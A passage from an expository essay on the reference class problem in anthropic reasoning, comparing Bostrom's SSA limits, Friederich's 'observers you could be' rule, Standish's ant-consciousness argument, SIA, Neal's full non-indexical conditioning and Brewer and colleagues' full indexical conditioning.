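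The reasoning about freak observers passes the test because it needs a class only slightly wider than the minimal one. Suppose you add observer-moments almost identical to yours but with slightly different temperature readings. If the true temperature is 2.7, ordinary observers cluster at that value and make up nearly all of the class. If it is 3.1, the class consists of freak observers and others with false readings, which are spread over many values, so only a small part of the class observes exactly what you do. Your measurement of 2.7 therefore strongly favours the first theory, and it still does as the class widens.

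A criticism of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's explanation of the direction of time is about as firm. Boltzmann supposed that we live in a random patch of order in an otherwise completely disordered universe. Small patches are far more common than large ones, so if he were right, we should expect to see much less order around us than we do. To reach this conclusion, your reference class only has to include people just like you who see a somewhat smaller patch.

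Carter's argument about evolution requires slightly more of the reference class. He reasons that if intelligent life had to pass through many very improbable steps, it would probably have appeared close to the time when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and we appeared well before that. The argument would fail if the class included only people who believe that their planet is about 4.5 billion years old, since hardly any of them could have appeared later, but that would be an odd class to choose.

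The doomsday argument fails the test because it requires a reference class that includes a great many observer-moments from the distant future. Bostrom thinks a reasonable person who expects those minds to be very different from ours can leave them out. He allows that a weaker version has more force, since it needs only a moderately wide class. This version counts against there being very large numbers of future people in states much like ours.

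Other problems have no single answer because the choice of class is open. Sleeping Beauty wakes on Monday. She wakes again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday, only if a fair coin lands tails. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. On Bostrom's theory, the answer is 1/2 if her class contains only the awakenings that she cannot tell apart. In his version of the story, it is 2/5 if she is the only observer and her class includes all her observer-moments. It approaches 1/3 if the class also contains a great many people outside the experiment.

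The test depends on which classes are reasonable, and Bostrom concedes in a footnote that we have little independent grasp of what "reasonable" means. Someone who thinks only very wide classes are reasonable could say the doomsday argument passes the test. Bostrom's main reason for allowing narrower classes is that people like Eve reach bad conclusions if they use the universal class, so his verdict on the doomsday argument will not persuade someone who accepts those conclusions.

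### Exactly the observers you could be

In an early chapter, *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom promises that the book's last two chapters will "finally resolve" the reference class problem. They instead set limits on the class. It must be at least slightly wider than the minimal one, it must not depend on arbitrary differences and, less firmly, it should be narrower than the universal one. He expects the choice within these limits to remain partly subjective, as the choice of ordinary priors is, and he ends by listing the problem among those that may contain "deep enigmas". Three years later, he still suspected there was no general rule for choosing the class.

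Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, proposes that your reference class should contain exactly the observers you could be, given your background information. In Dungeon, the class is all hundred prisoners, because nothing you know rules out any of the cells. An earlier proposal by the physicists Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin would admit only observers with the same information as you. Friederich finds this too strict, because the prisoners will have different memories, but this alone does not make it irrational for each of them to treat all hundred cells as equally likely.

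Friederich also argues that experiments cannot settle the question. The physicists Mark Srednicki and James Hartle had suggested testing each physical theory together with an assumption about the class, and keeping the combination that does best. Friederich replies that this is unlike tossing a coin to learn its bias, because there is no true probability distribution over the people you might be for evidence to reveal. On this view, a prisoner who learns that her cell is blue should just stop counting the prisoners in red cells among the people she could be.

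Bostrom's main example is a theory on which Jupiter's atmosphere contains far more intelligent beings than there are humans. Suppose the theory predicts a thousand of these Jovians for every human, and that you initially consider it exactly as likely as a theory that predicts none. If Jovians are in your class, finding that you are human cuts the probability that they exist from 50% to about 0.1%. But your background information already includes that you are human, along with your name and date of birth. You could not be a Jovian, so Jovians are outside the class and the probability stays at 50%.

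You can bring them back by setting aside your knowledge that you are human. Friederich thinks you would then hardly know what you were assuming. For instance, it is unclear whether someone who might be a Jovian still knows the results from human particle accelerators, and what prior they should assign to the existence of Jovians.

Yet if your background information includes the measured temperature of 2.7 degrees, then everyone you could be observes 2.7, and the measurement cannot support one theory over another, just as under the minimal class. Friederich accepts that to test a theory against a value we have already measured, we must leave that value out of the background. He offers two rough guidelines for what else to leave out. You should be able to work out which observers you could be on each theory, and to give reasons for your priors. Beyond that, he thinks there is probably "no single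 best recipe".

The rule therefore moves the subjective element into the choice of background information. This is still progress, because people who agree on the background must also agree on the class, which Bostrom's limits do not ensure. But the doomsday argument now depends on whether you set aside your date of birth. If you do, the class includes future people again and the probability shifts towards a smaller total number of people; otherwise it does not shift.

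Friederich's second guideline gives some reason to keep the date, because your evidence about the risks to humanity is hard to separate from your birth rank. If you set aside everything that reveals the date, you also lose much of the basis for your prior. A cosmologist who sets aside one measured temperature loses much less and can still compare the two theories on other grounds.

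## Why am I not an ant? Theories that drop the reference class

Bostrom's limits do not settle whether animals with simple minds belong to the reference class. By a common estimate, about 20 quadrillion ants are alive today, or about 2.5 million for each person. If ants are conscious and belong to your reference class, you were extremely unlikely to be human. To exclude them, you need a principled reason other than wanting to avoid this result.

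If you were certain that ants were conscious, you could only conclude that you were lucky to be human, because no rival hypothesis would gain support from it. But nobody is certain. Suppose you start with even odds between two hypotheses: that only humans are conscious, and that both humans and ants are. If the reference class includes every conscious being, it is 2.5 million times larger under the second hypothesis. Under SSA, the odds against ant consciousness then become 2.5 million to one, even though you haven't examined any ants.

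The same reasoning counts against other people being conscious. It implies that being you is eight billion times more likely if you alone are conscious than if all eight billion living people are. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that solipsism, the view that yours is the only mind, makes your evidence most probable, but they call this evidence weak. That is true if you spread your prior evenly over every possible human share of the conscious population, since the chance that humans are the majority then rises only from 1/2 to 3/4. But the evidence is very strong when you compare two sharply defined hypotheses, such as the two above.

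### Standish's argument from body mass

Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, accepts the improbability and uses it to infer which animals are conscious. He first addresses the objection that the same reasoning would absurdly imply that Chinese people are not conscious, since China has about fifty times as many people as Australia, where he was born.

He replies that the puzzle depends on how you put the question. About 20% of people are Chinese, so it is no surprise to be one of the other 80%. It is also unsurprising to come from a medium-sized country, because there are enough of them to make up for their smaller populations. By his figures, countries with 10 to 100 million people have about 2.1 billion people in total, compared with about 2.4 billion in India and China together.

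A more direct answer is that being Australian is only weak evidence that Chinese people are not conscious. If they were not, the class of conscious humans would be 80% of its present size, so being Australian would favour that hypothesis by a factor of only 1.25. The factor depends on how much the disputed group adds to the class, not on the fifty-to-one ratio between the two countries' populations. Anyone's ordinary reasons for thinking that Chinese people are conscious easily outweigh a factor of 1.25. This defence does not help with ants, because including them would make the class millions of times larger.

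Standish also worries that ants are a whole family of species and humans are only one, so he compares animals by body mass. He draws on two findings from ecology: a species' population density falls with body mass m as m^(-3/4), and the number of species of a given mass is proportional to the square root of the number of individuals of that mass. If P(m) is the distribution of individuals, then P(m) is proportional to P(m)^(1/2) × m^(-3/4), and therefore to m^(-3/2). Small animals thus vastly outnumber large ones. If the smallest conscious animal weighs a millionth of a gram, about as much as a tiny nematode worm, the probability that a random conscious animal weighs more than 10 kg is about 10^-5. If the smallest is an ant, the probability is about 10^-4.

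Standish asks how probable it is that all animals are conscious, given that you weigh more than 10 kg. By Bayes' theorem, this is the prior multiplied by 10^-5 and divided by the overall probability of having a body that large. He sets the prior to 1 and says that any lower value would strengthen his case. He cannot calculate the overall probability, so he adapts a rule of Gott's, under which you can be confident to degree c that it exceeds 1 − c. This gives c = 1 − √(10^-5), or 99.7% confidence that not all animals down to nematodes are conscious. The figure is 99% for animals down to ants, but about 90% for all mammals, which he considers too low to draw a conclusion.

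The last step fails because updating cannot lower a prior of 1. If you are certain that all animals are conscious, the overall probability of having a large body is also 10^-5, so the two figures cancel and you remain certain. The calculation needs a prior below 1 and a rival hypothesis. This table gives each rival a prior of 1/2 and uses Standish's distribution for the first two.

| Rival hypothesis | Chance of weighing over 10 kg if the rival is true | Probability that all animals are conscious |
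|---|---|---|
| Only animals at least as large as ants are conscious | 0.01% | 9% |
| Only animals of at least 2 grams, the mass of the smallest mammal, are conscious | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Only humans are conscious | nearly 100% | 0.001% |

Standish's conclusion survives, in that the probability falls a long way in every row. But his 99.7% depends on the choice of rival, so it is not a fact about nematodes. He also notes that the distribution's exact form is still conjectural and that the study behind the second finding covered only insects, not nematodes.

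The choice of variable matters too. Standish calculates that if all animals were conscious, you should expect to belong to a rare species, whereas humans are very numerous. He explains this mismatch by saying that someone born human is likely to be born when there are many humans. That explanation assumes you are human, but the argument from body mass works only without that assumption.

### Only those who can ask

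An ant cannot wonder why it is not a human, so perhaps only beings that can ask this kind of question belong to the reference class. Standish mentions this reply but chooses the widest class because it is unclear whether the narrower one would include all humans. He says his paper can also be read as an argument about who may belong to the class, with no bearing on consciousness.

The reply has to change the reference class so that it excludes ants whether or not they are conscious. The odds that ants are conscious then stay even. Pointing out that you already know you are not an ant is not enough, because if the class includes any conscious ants, being one of the few members who can ask the question is evidence that ants are not conscious.

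But "can ask" is ambiguous. If it means having thought about anthropic arguments, the class began only a few decades ago, and we have seen that the doomsday argument predicts an early end for such classes. If it means having the ability to think about them, the class includes most humans and probably many of our descendants. This reading excludes ants but leaves the doomsday argument as strong as it was.

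### How SIA cancels the class

SIA avoids having to choose. Suppose that on some hypothesis the reference class has N members, n of whom have exactly your evidence. SIA multiplies the prior probability of the hypothesis by N. SSA then multiplies the result by n/N, the chance that a random member has your evidence. So:

prior × N × (n/N) = prior × n.

The size of the class no longer appears in the result. Radford Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* gives this derivation and adds the condition that the class must include everybody who could have your evidence. Ants do not have your evidence, so n is the same whether or not they are conscious. Only one person has your birth rank, so n is also the same whether there will be 200 billion humans or 200 trillion.

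| | Ants conscious : only humans conscious | 200 trillion humans : 200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 : 1 | 19 : 1 |
| After SIA | 2,500,000 : 1 | 19,000 : 1 |
| After SSA as well | 1 : 1 | 19 : 1 |

You never actually hold the belief in the middle row. In Neal's example, bacteria outnumber us by about 10^21 to one, so SIA would at first make it almost certain that they were intelligent, but you have always known that you are not a bacterium. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, therefore prefers to define SIA as prior × n from the start, which avoids using a reference class to raise the probability and then lowering it again.

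In one of his examples, God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates one human and nine chimpanzees, and on tails ten humans. You are human. Under SSA alone, your credence in heads depends on whether chimpanzees are in the reference class, as in Olum's chimpanzee case. Under SIA it is 1/11 either way, because ten people could be you on tails and only one on heads.

### The presumptuous philosopher

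The drawback of SIA is that it strongly favours universes with many observers. In Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, physicists have two equally plausible theories, one on which the universe contains a trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion trillion. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more probable. If the experiment then favoured the first theory by a thousand to one, she would still give odds of a billion to one on the second.

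Whether the philosopher is being foolish depends on whether you were bound to exist. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, compares two situations involving wolves. If a forest contains either a pack of five or a pack of ten, and somebody is certain to show you a wolf from whichever pack is there, seeing the wolf gives you no evidence about the size of the pack. If both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to come from the larger one. Burock thinks the philosopher is in the first situation, because only one of her theories is true. Defenders of SIA think our existence is like a third situation, in which the forest has only one pack and you might easily have seen no wolf at all, so seeing one favours the larger pack.

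Carlsmith calls the philosopher's confidence a very bad result, but argues that SSA leads to the same kind of confidence. Suppose the Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and everyone elsewhere can tell that they are not at the centre. Two theories disagree about how large the sphere is. Both theories contain the same number of observers who could be you, so SIA favours neither before the experiment is run. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, you are nearly certain that the sphere is small. The doomsday argument has the same structure. Carlsmith also thinks it is worse to be confident about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, as SSA requires in cases like Adam and the deer.

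Neal defends the philosopher in some cases by imagining companions for us. According to one real astronomical theory, planets like ours form only in a narrow region of the galaxy, perhaps a tenth of it. The alternative is that they form everywhere. Neal supposes that, whichever theory is true, a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star. If those in the Sun discover us, and nobody knows whether the Sun is in the narrow region, they should favour the theory that planets like ours form everywhere by ten to one, because it makes such a planet ten times more likely at any given star. This is ordinary reasoning, and it gives the same result as applying SIA to our own existence.

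Under SSA alone, with only planet-dwellers in the reference class, we would stay at even odds, and the plasma beings would disagree with us despite having the same information. Putting both kinds of being in one class restores agreement, but the answer then depends on how many plasma beings there are. Both sides end at even odds if there are a dozen per star, and at ten to one if there are trillions. It is hard to see why their number should matter, since it is the same on both theories.

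This defence covers theories that differ in how densely observers are spread. Neal admits that it does not work for theories that differ in the size of the universe, and he draws no firm conclusion there because he thinks we have little basis for any prior over them. He also finds one case involving density troubling, in which you calculate that the galaxy has a thousand Earth-like planets, then repeat the calculation with a more accurate theory of gravity and get a billion. SIA would make you a million times more confident in the second figure before you had checked your working. Neal partly answers this by pointing out that we see no aliens, which limits how common intelligent species can be.

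SIA also leaves open who counts as sharing your evidence. Carlsmith counts observer-moments with the same experiences and apparent memories as yours. Ants and chimpanzees are clearly not among them. A computer simulation of your brain might be, if it is conscious, and you would then have to favour hypotheses with many such simulations. Whether something is conscious therefore still matters, but only if its experiences would be indistinguishable from yours.

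### Neal's full non-indexical conditioning

Neal prefers to give up both SSA and SIA. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, you condition on everything you know, including the fact that someone with all your memories exists, but not on the fact that this person is you. The method needs no reference class because you never treat yourself as a sample from anything.

In his example, you take part in an experiment that is equally likely to have any number of subjects from one to twenty. Everyone tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you considered only the fact that some subject got this result, twenty subjects would be about seven times as probable as one. But you also remember your school, your taste in music and your opinion of rice pudding. Each subject has the same tiny chance of matching all of that, so a group of twenty is twenty times as likely as a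 group of one to include a match. SIA gives the same result.

The ant problem does not arise, because whether ants are conscious makes no difference to whether somebody with your memories exists. The number of people born after you makes no difference either, so the doomsday shift also disappears. The presumptuous philosopher problem remains, because a larger population is more likely to include somebody with your memories.

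Like the minimal class, the method fails if the universe is so large that someone with your memories is bound to exist whichever theory is true, because no observation can then favour one theory over another. Neal estimates that a duplicate of you would be likely only if the universe were larger than the part we can see by a factor of 1 followed by about 30 billion zeros, but many cosmologists favour theories on which the universe is infinite. Neal recommends ignoring the problem for now, arguing that such distant regions should hardly affect what we believe about our own.

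Duplicates can also cause trouble for Neal's method in small worlds. Carlsmith describes a coin toss after which God makes ten people whose experiences are identical except for the colour of their jackets. On heads, one jacket is red and nine are blue, and on tails all ten are red. You see that your jacket is red. Somebody was certain to see a red jacket either way, so Neal's method leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Both SSA and SIA give the more sensible answer of 1/11.

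### Putting the selection back

Brewer and colleagues call their method full indexical conditioning (FIC). Neal had briefly mentioned the idea as a possible alternative to his own. You multiply the probability that somebody with your exact memories exists by the probability that a random draw from the reference class would pick that person.

Their reasoner, Alice, was born in Wales and wants to compare the populations of Wales and the United States. Each Welsh person has a tiny chance, ε, of having exactly Alice's life, so the probability that she exists is ε times the Welsh population. The chance of picking her is 1 divided by the combined population of the two countries. The product of these two probabilities is proportional to the Welsh share of the combined population, so being Welsh is some evidence that the share is large.

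This method does not support the presumptuous philosopher. If there are M observers, the chance that one of them is Alice is about εM, and the chance of picking her is 1/M. The product is about ε for any M of at least 1. Brewer and colleagues show that with Neal's method and a very open-minded prior, Alice's existence alone would make her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. With their own method, she learns little more than that observers had a reasonable chance of arising somewhere.

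But the doomsday shift returns, because Alice's memories include her birth rank. Only one person can have that rank, so her chance of existing is ε for any total large enough to include her, while the chance of picking her is still 1/N, where N is the total number of humans. In Bostrom's example, the probability of the smaller total again rises from 5% to 98%. Brewer and colleagues accept the 1/N factor. They also accept that, by the same reasoning, the last human alive should lower her estimate of how many people came before her. But they point out that she would have much better evidence about the past than we have about the future, so the factor would change her estimate less.

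FIC needs a reference class, and the authors require that class to be large enough for the question. If Alice wants to know what share of the United Kingdom is Welsh, her class must include the whole United Kingdom. If it contained only Alice, the chance of picking her would be 1, and FIC would become Neal's method, with the same presumptuous philosopher problem. By the same rule, someone who asks which animals are conscious would seem to need a class that includes every conscious animal, and the odds against ants being conscious would again be millions to one. The authors say we can study life in the universe without knowing whether ants or language models are conscious. That is true of their astronomical questions, but it does not help us decide whether ants are conscious.

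### Are reference classes an invention?

Carlsmith raises a more basic complaint, asking what could make one reference class correct and another wrong. SSA is easiest to picture if God picks a group of beings and makes you one of them at random, but no defender of SSA believes this happened. Without such a story, Carlsmith sees nothing to stop your class from consisting of yourself, Winston Churchill, the pigs that acted in the film *Babe* and five distant aliens. That class is obviously arbitrary, but he thinks every serious candidate is either arbitrary too or unworkable. The minimal class prevents you from learning from evidence. The universal class of observer-moments seems more natural, but it already includes many things you know you are not, so it is unclear why it should leave out rocks or electrons. Burock makes the similar point that the sampling arithmetic works just as well for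 marbles as for observers.

The best reply is Bostrom's comparison with prior probabilities, which are also partly subjective but which few people regard as an invention. Carlsmith grants that this makes reference classes more respectable, though he still counts it against a theory that it needs a second mysterious ingredient. Neal rejects the comparison because a prior expresses a belief about the world and a reference class does not. Two people may start with the same prior and agree about everything known of ants' brains and behaviour, yet differ by a factor of 2.5 million because one includes any conscious being in the reference class and the other includes only beings that can ask the question. Strong enough evidence about ants could still bring them to agree, but it would first have to overcome the difference created by their choice of reference class, which has nothing to do with ants.

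Defenders of SSA can also reply that SIA relies on an invented story. Carlsmith pictures SIA as God drawing people from a hat of possible people, so that you are more likely to exist if God draws more often. Carlsmith admits that this sounds like suspicious metaphysics and that it makes most sense if the number of possible people is finite. If each theory needs a true story behind it, SIA is therefore no better off than SSA. SIA does have a practical advantage, because its formula, prior × n, has no term for the size of the hat. People who disagree about how many possible people there are will still get the same probabilities, while people who disagree about SSA's reference class often will not.
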